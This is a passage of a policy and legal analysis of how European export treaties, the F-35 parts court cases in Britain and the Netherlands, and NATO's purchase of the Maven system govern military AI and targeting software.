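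In October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed in Toulouse on common rules on arms exports, which the German broadcaster DW described as legally binding. French officials said in Shephard Media's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports* that the deal removed either country's ability to halt a joint export, but the treaty that followed still allows objections. Spain's interest in joining led to that treaty, which the three countries signed in Paris on 17 September 2021.

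Britain asked to join in April 2023, but France did not accept the request until June 2025. Hill (2025), in *UK signs up to European defence export treaty*, suggests that poor relations between Britain and the EU after Brexit may explain the delay.

### Different rules for different kinds of joint work

The *Agreement on defence export controls*, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2025), deals separately with government programmes, cooperation between firms, and small contributions.

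| | What it covers | When a partner may object | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | Programmes that two or more of the governments run together, and their subsystems | Only if the export "compromises its direct interests or its national security" | Two months from learning of the proposed export |
| Article 2 | Projects between firms that the governments concerned have recognised as industrial cooperation | The same | The same |
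| Article 3 | Other parts that a firm in one member country supplies for a system made in another, up to 20 per cent of its value | The same | None, but the supplier's government must issue licences "without delay" |

Under Article 1, a government must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations begin, and give them the information they need to assess it. A partner that intends to object has two months to say so. The governments must then immediately begin high-level talks, and the objecting partner must make every effort to propose alternatives. As in the fighter treaty, the talks have no deadline or arbitrator.

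Article 2 adds a step at the start, in which the firms submit a joint description of their project and the governments decide whether it is in their shared interest, brings their defence industries closer together and involves continued cooperation. The firms must report any later change that affects the nature of the project. This could be a useful check on AI, since a drone project that began with surveillance and later added target selection has probably changed in nature. But the treaty does not mention software updates, and the firms make the first judgement about what to report.

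The agreement does not define "direct interests". A government might argue that helping to arm a force that attacks civilians would damage its direct interests, but the agreement does not list harm to civilians as a separate ground for objecting. It does refer to the members' commitments under the Arms Trade Treaty. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, described a presumption in favour of exports "compatible with international law". On that reading, the agreement cannot oblige a member to license an unlawful transfer.

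### What a small supplier gives up

Lawyers call the 20 per cent rule the "de minimis" principle, from the Latin for trifling matters. If Article 3 applies, the country exporting the finished system has "sole responsibility" for checking the sale against the members' shared international and EU commitments. The supplier's government may ask for proof that the part went into the system, but not for an end-user certificate, in which a buyer states who will use the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission.

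The rule covers only goods on the EU's Common Military List, and an annex excludes some of those. The exclusions are mostly weapons and major components:

- machine guns, fully automatic military rifles and larger guns, with their ammunition;
- bombs, torpedoes, rockets, missiles and mines, along with many of their fuzes, warheads, homing heads and propulsion systems;
- chassis and turrets for battle tanks;
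- engines for crewed military aircraft, and complete airframes for combat aircraft.

The annex does not list autonomy software or the engines and airframes of uncrewed aircraft, so software that chooses targets for a reusable drone can qualify for the simplified treatment. A homing head that steers a torpedo to its target cannot qualify, whatever its price. British readers could easily have missed this difference, because the 2025 edition's English translation omits the annex, which appears only in the German text.

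At first, Britain required firms to apply individually under Article 3. The UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), published in March, required each firm to describe the final system, state the maximum British share and name the final recipients. Since 9 September 2026, firms have also been able to use an open general licence. *UK general licence authorises de minimis exports to France, Germany & Spain* (O'Kane, 2026) traces this licence to Article 26 of Britain's Export Control Order 2008.

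This licence covers specified military goods, software and technology sent to France, Germany or Spain. The recipient must build them into a final system for export, and British content must not exceed 20 per cent of the system's value. Firms must say where they keep their records so that officials can inspect them. The Export Control Joint Unit explains that the final system may go to any destination the licence does not exclude. The list of excluded destinations is probably Britain's most important remaining control, but it works by country, so it applies equally to a coastguard and to an army unit with a record of unlawful strikes.

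### A drone that crosses the threshold

Suppose a German manufacturer offers a drone system for €50 million to a country outside the agreement. British firms supply €4 million of autonomy software and €5 million of sensors, which together make up 18 per cent of the price. If the general licence covers both products and does not exclude the buyer, the firms can ship the software and sensors to Germany without asking British officials about this sale. The German government alone decides whether the drone may go to the buyer.

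Before the sale, the software firm adds an upgrade that costs €2 million. This raises British content to €11 million and the price to €52 million, so the British share is about 21 per cent. Article 3 and the general licence no longer apply, so the British firms need another licence. British officials can then ask who will use the drone, require an undertaking from that user, and refuse under their ordinary licensing criteria without showing an exceptional situation. Germany still decides whether the finished drone can be exported, but it can no longer deliver this version unless Britain licenses the British parts.

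The sensor maker is in the same position, although its product has not changed, because the treaty counts all of a country's content together. The German manufacturer has to calculate the shares, so the sensor maker would depend on it to find out that the upgrade had taken the total over the limit.

The firms could ask the governments to recognise their work as industrial cooperation under Article 2. Recognition would restore the presumption in favour of export, but the firms would have to show continued cooperation and would still need licences.

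An upgrade of *u* million euros keeps British content within the limit if (9 + *u*)/(50 + *u*) is no more than 0.20, so the upgrade can be worth at most €1.25 million. At that value the share is exactly 20 per cent, and the treaty is inconsistent about whether this is allowed. Article 3 requires a share "below" the agreed percentage, while the annex requires one that "does not exceed" it. Britain's general licence follows the annex, so it allows a share of exactly 20 per cent.

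### Is price a sensible measure for software?

Basing the rule on price has advantages. Officials in four countries can check a price on an invoice without understanding how the product works, and a firm can estimate its share before it signs a contract. The government of a firm that supplies only a cheap radio part cannot veto a €50 million sale. ITAR, by contrast, applies to a controlled part however little it costs.

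For software, though, the price depends heavily on how the firms write the contract. The treaty leaves maintenance, spare parts, training and repairs out of the system's total value. In the example, the software firm could charge €1 million of its upgrade as operator training, or the German manufacturer could add more German equipment:

| Version of the drone | British content | Total price | British share |
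|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €9 million | €50 million | 18% |
| With the upgrade | €11 million | €52 million | 21.2% |
| With the upgrade, but €1 million of it charged as training | €10 million | €51 million | 19.6% |
| With the upgrade and €4 million of extra German radios | €11 million | €56 million | 19.6% |

In the last three rows, the drone runs the same software and could make the same mistakes, but British officials decide on this particular sale in only one of them.

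The treaty also does not define maintenance, which makes updates after delivery hard to classify. A monthly correction to the navigation software looks like maintenance, but a retrained target-recognition model might arrive under the same support contract, at no extra charge, and change which vehicles the drone flags for attack. If officials accept the new model as maintenance, its price does not count towards the 20 per cent, and the treaty gives it the same simplified treatment as the original software.

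Very cheap models may not count towards a country's share. The final manufacturer has to trace what a direct supplier bought from another member country only if that supplier accounts for more than 2 per cent of the system's value. On a €50 million drone, the threshold is €1 million. If a German electronics firm sells the manufacturer a €900,000 computer containing a British recognition model that cost €300,000, the manufacturer can leave the model out of the British share.

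The threshold also applies to each country separately. If British, French and Spanish content each made up 19 per cent of a German drone's value, or 57 per cent in total, each supplier's government would still be expected to leave the export decision to Germany.

A better rule for AI would depend on what the software does. The members already apply this principle to homing heads and fuzes, which they exclude whatever they cost. They could add software that selects, ranks or recognises targets to the same annex. It would be hard to define, because an ordinary surveillance camera also recognises vehicles, and firms would complain that the most advanced projects had lost their fast route. But excluding the software from Article 3 need not bring back the old vetoes, since a long-term project could still qualify under Article 2. Officials would at least have to examine the project before the software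 was transferred.

### What ministers told Parliament

The British government's main argument was commercial. In his statement to Parliament, *Defence Export Controls Agreement*, Pollard (2025), the minister for defence readiness and industry, promised firms in multinational programmes less paperwork and more certainty. Britain also wants to become Europe's leading defence exporter. Pollard mentioned an £8 billion sale of Typhoon fighters to Turkey. Britain builds the Typhoon with Germany, Italy and Spain, so ministers care about those partners' consent to exports. The agreement could make German or Spanish objections to such sales less likely, but Italy is not a member.

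The Lords committee examined the treaty in October 2025 and supported accession. It thought the agreement could help avoid some of the problems that had arisen with multinational supply chains, and that British export controls would remain rigorous. The Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report* thanks the committee for its "constructive scrutiny" and answers no specific criticism. The committee came closest to raising a concern in its attention to rigour, and ministers responded by promising to keep assessing "each licence application" against the existing criteria.

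That promise is accurate but covers less than it appears to. Under the general licence that followed nine months later, firms do not apply for individual transfers, so officials do not assess them. Officials made their only judgement when they chose the permitted goods and excluded destinations. As in AUKUS, this may remove the only official in the supplier's country who would have asked what a privately funded model was for. British officials may also know less about how the buyer uses the drone. A state's responsibility for aiding another state's unlawful act depends partly on what it knew, so the arrangement could make Britain harder to hold responsible even though the drone would be no safer.

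### The fighter that was supposed to benefit

The largest project these rules were meant to help was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain later joined. It was to combine a new fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network linking them. France and Germany both considered exports crucial to making the aircraft viable. A 2020 study by French and German researchers, discussed in the French Senate's *Make international cooperation smoother*, listed arms exports among the disagreements the two countries could negotiate. As a government programme, FCAS would have come under Article 1, with no need to calculate anyone's share.

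Despite the export rules, Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed in June 2026 to abandon the joint fighter, a project worth about €100 billion. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) describes months of deadlock over control and specifications between France's Dassault Aviation and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. The air forces also wanted different aircraft, and Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

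The FCAS network may survive. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* reports that a German official told AFP the "actual core of FCAS" would continue as a European system connecting aircraft and drones.

FCAS had also produced some of Europe's more detailed public work on responsible military AI. From 2019, Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE ran an expert forum that proposed building ethical and legal requirements into the system's design from the start and keeping a human responsible for the use of force. Airbus specialists tried applying an EU checklist for trustworthy AI to possible FCAS functions, including target recognition. The checklist covers areas including human oversight, technical robustness and accountability, and could have given reviewers in the three countries a common set of questions. But it is voluntary, and a licensing office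 applying the export agreement does not have to ask whether anyone has completed it.

Much of that work could still apply to the combat cloud, which may carry target information between aircraft even if France and Germany now build separate fighters. If the governments continue to develop the cloud together, Article 1 will govern its export. If French and German firms instead supply each other with software for national aircraft, some of it could fall under the 20 per cent rule. For example, a €2 million targeting program would be 2 per cent of the price of a €100 million fighter.

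## The F-35 in court: who answers for parts in a shared programme

The F-35 lawsuits in Britain and the Netherlands concern aircraft parts, but they are relevant to military AI because they tested what a partner state must do when equipment from a joint weapons programme may reach a force that breaks the law. Human rights groups brought both cases over Israel's use of the fighter in Gaza. Both governments now block direct deliveries of parts to Israel, but the parts can still reach it through the United States.

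### The shared spares pool

The F-35 programme has eight partner nations: the United States, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark, Canada and Australia. Their firms make parts for assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and for the Global Spares Pool, a shared stock that keeps existing aircraft flying. Israel is one of 12 countries that buy the aircraft through the US Foreign Military Sales programme rather than as partners, and it can draw on the pool.

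Britain supplies more F-35 parts than any partner except the United States, and is the only source of many critical ones. According to the High Court judgment by Males and Steyn (2025), any new F-35 for Israel will contain British parts, but a spare part that Israel takes from the shared pool may or may not be British.

The claimants in the British case proposed excluding Israel by telling the pool's operators not to send British parts there. Keith Bethell, a senior Ministry of Defence official, answered that the US government owns all the spares and that the partners would have to agree to any such change. A memorandum between the partners, last updated in 2021, governs the programme. British officials had raised the matter informally with the programme's joint office several times since early 2024, without success.

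The judges accepted Bethell's evidence. The special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents a claimant's interests in secret hearings, also conceded that Britain could not keep its parts from Israel on its own. The obstacle was therefore more legal and political than technical. On the assembly lines, for example, officials know which air force will receive each aircraft, but Britain had no right to order that its parts be kept out of Israel's. The memorandum and much of the evidence about the other partners' positions are secret, so outsiders cannot check how firmly those partners would have refused.

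Israel has a similar worry about its own parts. In June 2026, *Israel fears Turkish F-35 deal could put Israeli-made parts in Ankara's hands* (Eichner, 2026) described concern that the Trump administration might readmit Turkey to the programme, seven years after it was removed for buying a Russian air-defence system.

### When a state must refuse an export

Four rules mattered in the two cases. Two come from the Arms Trade Treaty, one from the EU's Common Position on arms exports, and one from Britain's licensing criteria.

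| Rule | When the government must refuse | Can it weigh other interests? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | It knows that the items would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | It finds an "overriding risk" of harm, such as a serious violation of humanitarian law | Disputed; Britain says benefits to peace and security can outweigh the risk |
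| EU Common Position, Article 2(2)(c) | There is a "clear risk" that the items might be used for a serious violation of humanitarian law | No |
| British criterion 2(c) | The same "clear risk" | Not under the criterion, but ministers can announce an exception to Parliament |

An export can fail the EU test and still be allowed under Article 6(3), because a government can see a clear risk that the goods might be misused without knowing that they would be.

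### Britain's exemption for the F-35

In July 2024 British officials concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza. Their main reasons were its treatment of detainees and the effect of the war on civilians. The foreign secretary, David Lammy, advised that there was a clear risk of misuse and called this "the only conclusion available to him". On 2 September 2024 the government suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel, but it exempted F-35 parts unless the exporter could identify them as going to Israel.

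The government argued that stopping the supply of F-35 parts would do more damage than continuing it, but did not claim that the parts were free of the risk it had found. The defence secretary advised that even a brief disruption "would have a profound impact on international peace and security", because F-35s are a significant part of NATO's defences against Russia. He also expected a suspension to weaken American confidence in Britain.

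Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, had sued in December 2023 and now directed its claim at the exemption. Its best argument was that ministers had already found a clear risk in their own assessment, so the court could rule on Britain's conduct without first ruling on Israel's. It read Article 6(3) as covering what a state should have known as well as what it did know. It also complained that ministers had closely examined the consequences of stopping exports but had never estimated how much harm continuing them might do.

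Amnesty International UK and Human Rights Watch intervened in the case. They argued that the duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as there is a "serious risk" of it, and that no exemption is then possible, according to *UK Arms Exports to Israel*, a statement from their lawyers, DPG.

The government replied that Article 6(3) requires actual knowledge and that Article 7 allows a state to balance good and bad consequences. It argued that a suspension would cause immediate damage, whereas the misuse of a British part was uncertain, and Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war. It also maintained its narrow reading of Common Article 1, under which a state need not ensure that other states obey the Geneva Conventions, but acknowledged that this may be a minority view.

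### What the British courts decided, and what they left open

On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring its claim. Males and Steyn found the ministers' decision rational. Britain could not exclude Israel unilaterally, so it had a "blunt choice" between accepting the exemption and withdrawing from the programme. The judges also held that ministers had good reason to depart from their licensing criteria and that British export law gave them the power to do so.

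The court did not decide whether the exemption complied with the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions or the Genocide Convention. A treaty does not become part of English law until Parliament enacts it, and the judges held that the choice about a vital defence programme belonged to ministers. They added that if a court could consider the question at all, it should ask only whether the government's view of international law was "tenable", meaning reasonably arguable. They thought it was, though a tenable view can still be wrong.

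The judges also made no finding on whether Israel had committed genocide or war crimes. Al-Haq had argued that the exports risked helping people to commit crimes under British law, but the judges left that question to prosecutors and the criminal courts. In their view, the exemption is lawful under English law, but no British court has found that it complies with international law.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025, for a narrower reason. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State for Business*, relied on the High Court's finding that the business secretary had made an exception to the licensing criteria for the F-35 instead of applying them, so there was no policy decision for the court to compare with the treaties. Dingemans allowed that the Court of Appeal might describe the limits on judges differently from the High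 Court. That question is open for a later case, and lawyers should not normally cite either judgment as a precedent, because both only refuse permission.

Under this reasoning, a minister who applies the criteria badly may be easier to challenge than one who openly sets them aside. The Campaign Against Arms Trade's statement *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* objects that the government has refused to set any upper limit on the crimes it would tolerate. The objection has force, since Dingemans accepted that ministers could decide that the need to supply the pool outweighed the risk, however serious the risk was.

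*Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, by GLAN, the legal group that worked with Al-Haq, criticises an "accountability gap" in which neither Parliament nor the courts have held ministers to account. The judges stressed that Parliament can still press ministers to change the policy, but the memorandum behind the ministers' main argument is secret.

Britain has since tightened its other restrictions on arms exports to Israel. By September 2026 it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences, according to *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (Eichner, 2026). When officials assess an application, they must now also consider that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory is unlawful. British parts for the F-35 pool are still largely exempt.

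Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Britain to mark its boxes of parts "not to be used in Israel", as she says the Dutch do. *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026) reports that she considers the obstacle political, not legal. The High Court examined essentially the same proposal. The Americans would know from a label what Britain wanted, but they own the spares and would not have to comply unless the partners agreed. The judges also doubted that the Dutch had restricted indirect exports any more than Britain had.

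### The Dutch case

The Netherlands makes F-35 parts and hosts one of the three regional warehouses for American-owned spares. The Dutch case mainly concerned shipments from that warehouse. In 2016 a Dutch minister issued a general licence with no end date that allowed shipments of parts to Israel and other F-35 users without a separate decision on each delivery. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reassessed the licence and left it in place.

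Three Dutch organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, asked a court to stop exports of F-35 parts to Israel. They lost in December 2023, but on 12 February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk of serious violations and gave the state seven days to stop exporting parts whose final destination was Israel. The minister then excluded Israel from the general licence.

Daily Sabah's *Dutch government ordered to review F-35 parts export license to Israel* reported that Dutch government lawyers argued the ban would achieve nothing because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. British ministers, by contrast, were concerned that a ban would disrupt every F-35 fleet. Both arguments are plausible, because the programme could ship spares from another warehouse much more easily than it could find another maker of ejection seats. Together, they would excuse almost any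 supplier as either too replaceable for a ban to matter or too important to stop.

The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the appeal ruling on 3 October 2025. It first held that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the EU Common Position required the minister to reassess the 2016 licence when the facts changed. Both say that a state "is encouraged" to reassess a licence when it receives relevant new information, which the court did not read as a duty.

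The court's independent adviser, Vlas (2024), had disagreed, finding a duty in the treaty and EU rules when read together with the Geneva Conventions (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for focusing on the rules' wording and neglecting their purpose, which is partly to protect civilians. The court's reading fits the text better, since states that wanted a duty could have written one, but it allows a licence with no end date to become outdated.

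A minister who does choose to reassess has much less freedom. The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) held that the minister must then apply the "clear risk" test and, if there is such a risk, may no longer allow use of the licence. The Dutch government took this to mean that it cannot weigh wider foreign-policy interests in a reassessment. This is the main legal difference from Britain, where ministers found the same kind of risk and let the needs of the alliance outweigh it. Dutch law makes the international criteria binding through a decree on strategic goods, whereas the British criteria are guidance.

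The ruling also gives ministers a reason not to reassess a licence, because they have to apply the test only if they do. Under the ruling, neither the treaty nor the EU rules require a reassessment, though Parliament may demand one and campaigners may embarrass a government that avoids it.

The Supreme Court agreed that the three organisations could rely on the export rules, because those rules partly exist to protect individual civilians. But it held that the appeal judges should not have assessed the risk themselves, because judges must show great restraint on security and foreign policy, especially in urgent proceedings like these. The court therefore gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence, and the organisations could challenge the result. The court interpreted the arms-export rules, which the British judges had not done, but it too made no finding of its own about Israel's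 conduct.

On 14 November 2025 the government kept Israel excluded from the general licence. A ceasefire had begun on 10 October, and ministers thought one month was too short to judge whether it would last. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, promised another reassessment within six months. PAX's *Crucial victory* welcomed the decision as recognition that a clear risk remained, but the letter does not explicitly state that such a risk exists.

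The letter also said that the court's order and the reassessment did not cover exports to other countries. A Dutch part can therefore still go to an American factory and reach Israel inside a finished aircraft. The state secretary for foreign affairs, de Vries, told parliament that even the limited ban might lead others to see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner.

### How far the comparison with software holds

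Some differences between military software and spare parts could help a supplier control the software, but others make control harder. Much depends on whether the buyer runs a model on its own computers or uses it over a network while it runs on the supplier's computers.

| | Spare part | Model on the buyer's computers | Model on the supplier's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier identify the user? | Often not, once the part is in a pool | Yes, if each country gets its own version or access key | Yes, if each country has its own account |
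| What happens when supply stops? | Aircraft become unusable as parts wear out | The last version keeps working but may become outdated | Access ends at once |
| Can the supplier recall it? | Only if the user returns it | No, because the user may have copied it | The user never had a copy |
| What does the supplier learn about its use? | Mostly orders and faults | Whatever logs and failure reports the user sends | Potentially every request and result |

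Britain argued that it could not exclude one user from the supply of F-35 parts. Its main difficulty was that the Americans owned the spares and the partners had to agree. A government whose firms gave each country its own access key to shared software would find that harder to argue, but ownership could still be an obstacle. If one partner owned a common release and distributed it to every air force, the firm that wrote the recognition model might have no more say over who used it than the maker of an ejection seat does. A partner that wants to be able to withhold updates from one country would need to write that right into the programme agreement before it delivers the first version.

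#### What a supplier would know

A firm that retrains a model on footage from a customer's missions may see evidence of unlawful attacks. As with the rule on aid or assistance, this evidence could make it harder for the firm's government to plead ignorance under Article 6(3), but the firm's knowledge does not automatically count as the government's. A licence could require the firm to report suspected unlawful attacks to its government, but customers may then refuse to share combat data, and some governments may prefer not to ask for such reports.

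Each update also gives officials a chance to reconsider the export. If a firm needed a separate licence for each monthly update, officials would make 12 decisions a year and could not rely on the Dutch finding that an existing licence needs no reassessment. Under a general licence like the one the Dutch issued in 2016, they might make none. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, an academic article on the ruling, treats the legal validity of such licences in multinational defence projects as a fundamental issue. The British open licences for joint programmes raise the same problem. One compromise would leave navigation and security fixes under a general licence and require a separate decision for any update that changes how the software recognises or ranks targets.

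The export rules differ in how well they cover software. The Arms Trade Treaty covers certain conventional arms, their ammunition, and parts and components, but does not mention software. The EU criteria apply to "military technology or equipment", and the EU's Common Military List includes software. A partner outside the EU might therefore have to rely on its national rules to stop an update that is sent separately from the weapon.

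#### Withholding updates

Withholding an update can also increase the danger to civilians. Suppose version 7 of a model wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military, and version 8 wrongly flags 1 per cent. If the supplier withholds version 8 because it objects to the customer's conduct, the customer can keep using version 7, with its higher error rate. The supplier could provide the correction and withhold new functions, but a more accurate model may also help the customer carry out more attacks. A government would have to decide whether the reduction in errors outweighs the harm from additional attacks, and would need the customer's data to do so.

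Software could make some conditions of use easier to enforce. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government noted that the Hague Court of Appeal had left room for a new licence if a wider regional war broke out, provided that Israel did not use its F-35s in Gaza. A parts supplier can only rely on the buyer's promise and look for evidence of a breach, whereas a software supplier could block target recognition inside a mapped area. The block would fail if the aircraft's position data were wrong, and a buyer with the model's weights might move them into another program without the block.

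A stronger option is an access key that expires unless the supplier renews it. This would let the supplier stop the software even after delivery, if the customer could not bypass the key. But few air forces would want a foreign government to be able to disable their aircraft during a war, and a legal reviewer would have to consider what happens if a key expires in flight. Running the model on the supplier's computers gives even more control, but it suits planning software better than a fighter that may lose its data link.

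Once a customer has a working copy of a model's weights and can run them without the supplier's permission, stopping updates will not take the model away. A government that regrets licensing aircraft parts can refuse the next shipment, and the fleet will gradually run short of parts. Governments should therefore assess the first delivery of a model more strictly than the first delivery of a spare part, and consider wars the customer might fight years later.

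## NATO's Maven software: one system, many rules of engagement

NATO's headquarters use an American AI system called Maven to combine intelligence, plan operations and support targeting. Staff from many countries can work from the same information, but each government still decides what its own forces may attack and on what evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people needs a legal review. Only states have a duty to conduct these reviews, so NATO cannot settle the matter by conducting one itself.

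### What NATO bought, and who uses it

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's technology, completed its purchase of Maven from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. The main user is Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters in Belgium, known as SHAPE. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists the system's uses as "intelligence fusion and targeting", battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions. NATO took only six months from defining its requirement to buying the system. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*.

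Maven's basic function is to combine information that used to sit in separate databases. An officer might see a drone video, a radar track and an intelligence report on one map and realise that all three concern the same vehicle. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) explains that this appeals to NATO because the alliance has struggled for decades with incompatible equipment, including fuel nozzles that do not fit other members' tanks.

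NATO did not disclose the price of its Maven software. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) puts it at €480 million, but that figure may have been mistakenly taken from the $480 million Maven contract that the US Army awarded Palantir in 2024.

The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NCIA confirmed that it met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network, and the American colonel in charge of the project said this authorised its use "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". Security accreditation shows only that a system protects secrets well enough, so it is not evidence that the system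 identifies targets accurately or that anyone has checked its use against humanitarian law.

Little is known about the AI models in Maven. NATO says the system can work with any model, gives those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as examples, and plans to add more. Both companies make large language models, which could summarise reports or draft plans. NATO has not said which models recognise or rank targets, how often they make mistakes, or who tests a new model before staff use it.

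NATO has reported using Maven in an exercise to automate scripts and the opposing force's responses. The Times described a more operational use, tracking Russian forces, according to a summary in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026). SHAPE and the joint headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands received Maven first, and NATO plans to extend it to all headquarters under Allied Command Operations. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do, and needed to be careful about putting data in and taking data out.

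Some members also use the software in their own forces. NATO said in 2025 that Maven was already active in nine member countries. France and Germany have decided against it, and France has built its own system, Arcadia. The Dutch were still evaluating Maven in July 2026, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), though they have used other Palantir software on a small scale since 2010.

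Officers can be involved with Maven through NATO even if their own country refuses to use it. A French general at SHAPE received the letter confirming that the system was ready, and the German general who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO exercises, praised its use there. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that the Bundeswehr is doing without the software. But in a NATO operation, German pilots could receive a target that a headquarters found with it.

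### Does advice on targets need a legal review?

Article 36 requires a review of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. Maven is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is about whether it is a means or method of warfare.

Buchan argues that targeting software is a means of warfare because it directly affects a force's capacity to attack, even if a person makes the final decision. The examples are three Israeli systems that help analysts find targets: Gospel suggests buildings and other structures, Lavender identifies suspected members of armed groups, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Other scholars whom Buchan cites apply a similar test to surveillance equipment, which they say needs a review if it collects and processes information that a force uses in targeting.

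The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI built into a weapon as part of the means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use their weapons as part of the method. According to Buchan, Klonowska (2020) also considered decision-support systems to be at least methods of warfare in *Article 36*. A blog post published by the ICRC (2022) goes further and proposes replacing the idea of a weapons review with a review of "technologies of warfare".

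The counterargument is that a decision-support system cannot hurt anyone unless a person acts on its output. In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt describes Gospel and Lavender as tools that sort information for analysts, who then make the legal judgement. As Schmitt understands the Israeli process, a more senior intelligence officer checks the analyst's conclusion, and a separate planning team decides whether and how to attack. He also suggests that failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions, because a human analyst might miss relevant information. The article does not discuss Article 36, but its account supports the view that legal scrutiny should focus on the attack rather than the database.

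If anything that informs targeting is a means of warfare, lawyers might have to review weather forecasts and spreadsheets. The word "method" does not cover every tactic or office procedure either.

Another objection is that a review might accomplish little. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) accepts that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass an Article 36 review. It locates the danger in how an army uses such systems, especially the speed and the number of targets. Dorsey made a similar criticism of Maven after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, in which, according to Kort.news, the attackers hit 5,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of one every 69 seconds. Many teams work at once and may prepare targets months ahead, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on a particular target, but we can tell how many decisions the lawyers and commanders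 had to keep up with.

The case for a review seems stronger the more Maven is used for targeting. A reviewer could approve the software on condition that staff check the original intelligence or that no one uses the ranking to attack homes. Reviewers can address the reasonable worry about spreadsheets by looking at each function separately. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend this approach in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), with reviewers establishing what a system does and whether international law regulates that function.

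| Possible use of Maven | Is a review needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scripts for an exercise | No | It affects no real attack |
| Mapping terrain | Probably not | Buchan does not count mapping tools as a means of warfare |
| Tracking enemy units | Yes, if staff use the tracks to choose targets | The same track could serve for defence, warning or attack |
| Summarising intelligence reports | Yes, if targeting staff rely on the summaries | A summary could leave out the one report that mentions a school |
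| Ranking possible targets | Yes | The ranking affects what commanders consider attacking |

Maven's functions can change without a new purchase. Maven grew out of an American project that began as a tool for analysing video. Operators experimented with the tool and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this shift "intention creep" and consider it a possible reason for a fresh review. NATO's plan to add more models creates a similar problem, because a reviewer who approved one model for summarising reports would know little about how its replacement performs.

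State practice does not settle the dispute. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, found that states had not yet addressed it systematically. The Dutch and Swiss practice of reviewing missile sensors does not cover headquarters software with no weapon attached. Denmark's military manual refers to weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. Under the narrower American policy, Pentagon lawyers could exclude Maven from weapons reviews, even though an American company makes it and American forces use it.

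In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) base the duty to review on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. The article does not mention weapons, means or methods, so the duty does not depend on how those terms are defined. It also continues to apply after a system enters service, which suits software that is delivered as a service and keeps changing. Common Article 1 binds every NATO member, but the American government still treats its reviews only as policy, so the argument may persuade Norwegian lawyers without changing American practice.

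### Who could review it for an alliance

Like GIGO, the organisation that runs the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme, NATO has no Article 36 duty of its own. According to Goussac and Liivoja's 2025 article, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons when the Protocol was negotiated in the 1970s, but the idea won little support. The negotiating states left the job to national governments.

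The duty to review NATO's copy of Maven is harder to assign to particular governments. A member that has joined the Protocol and bought Maven for its own forces has clearly acquired it, and must review the targeting functions if they are a means of warfare. A member that has only sent officers to SHAPE could argue that NATO acquired the software and that the member itself has adopted nothing. That argument is weak if the member's government approved the purchase and expects its forces to act on the results. If it held, 30 states with a duty to review could avoid reviewing targeting software by buying it through an agency that has no such duty.

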